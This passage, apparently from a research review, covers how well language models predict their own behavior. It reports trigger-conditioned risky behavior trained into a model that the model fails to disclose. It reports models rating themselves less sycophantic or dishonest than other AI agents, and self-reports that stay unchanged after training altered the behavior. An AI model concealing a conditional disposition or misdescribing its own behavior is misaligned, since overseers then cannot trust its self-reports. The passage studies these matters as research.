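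Conditional behavior is a more serious difficulty. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It made the right choices on almost all new examples, but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results on this task, possibly because the models differed. Still, a model can acquire a conditional disposition without being able to describe it, and many ordinary dispositions are conditional, such as giving way to users in medicine but not in algebra.

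These experiments support the view that a common cause is possible, because one change to a model can alter both its behavior and how it describes itself. They don't show that ordinary training usually has this effect. Fine-tuning on hundreds of consistently risky choices produces a simple, extreme tendency, while a model's usual dispositions come from many kinds of text and feedback.

### Predicting ordinary behavior

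Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-descriptions of these ordinary dispositions in separate conversations. They ran nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, discrimination and lying under pressure, on six small or medium-sized models and on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model predicted how often it would show a given behavior under different conditions, for example how often it would abandon a correct answer in each of several academic subjects. The researchers then correlated these predictions with the model's measured behavior across the conditions.

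| What the model received and predicted | Average correlation with its behavior |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation; its own behavior | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation; AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions; its own behavior | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions; AI agents in general | 0.28 |

Specific information improved predictions, as the Theory of Planned Behavior would suggest, but asking a model about itself did not. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject, so its self-report could not be used to identify where it gave way most. On the evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

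Similar training texts could explain this pattern without any self-knowledge, because models that learn from them may acquire both similar behavior and a similar picture of how AI assistants behave. A model's self-report would then predict its own behavior somewhat, and other models' behavior about as well. Blandfort and Pawar found nearly that result. When the predictions used the exact questions, their average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior. A small signal specific to the individual model may remain, since these predictions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behavior after Blandfort and Pawar removed what other models' behavior could predict.

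Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models became better at predicting the behavior covered by the training, but the improvement did not extend broadly to other evaluations or other forms of question. The training also changed the behavior itself. For instance, a model that learned from its record that it gives way to 60 percent of users might give way to only 40 percent afterward but still report 60 percent.
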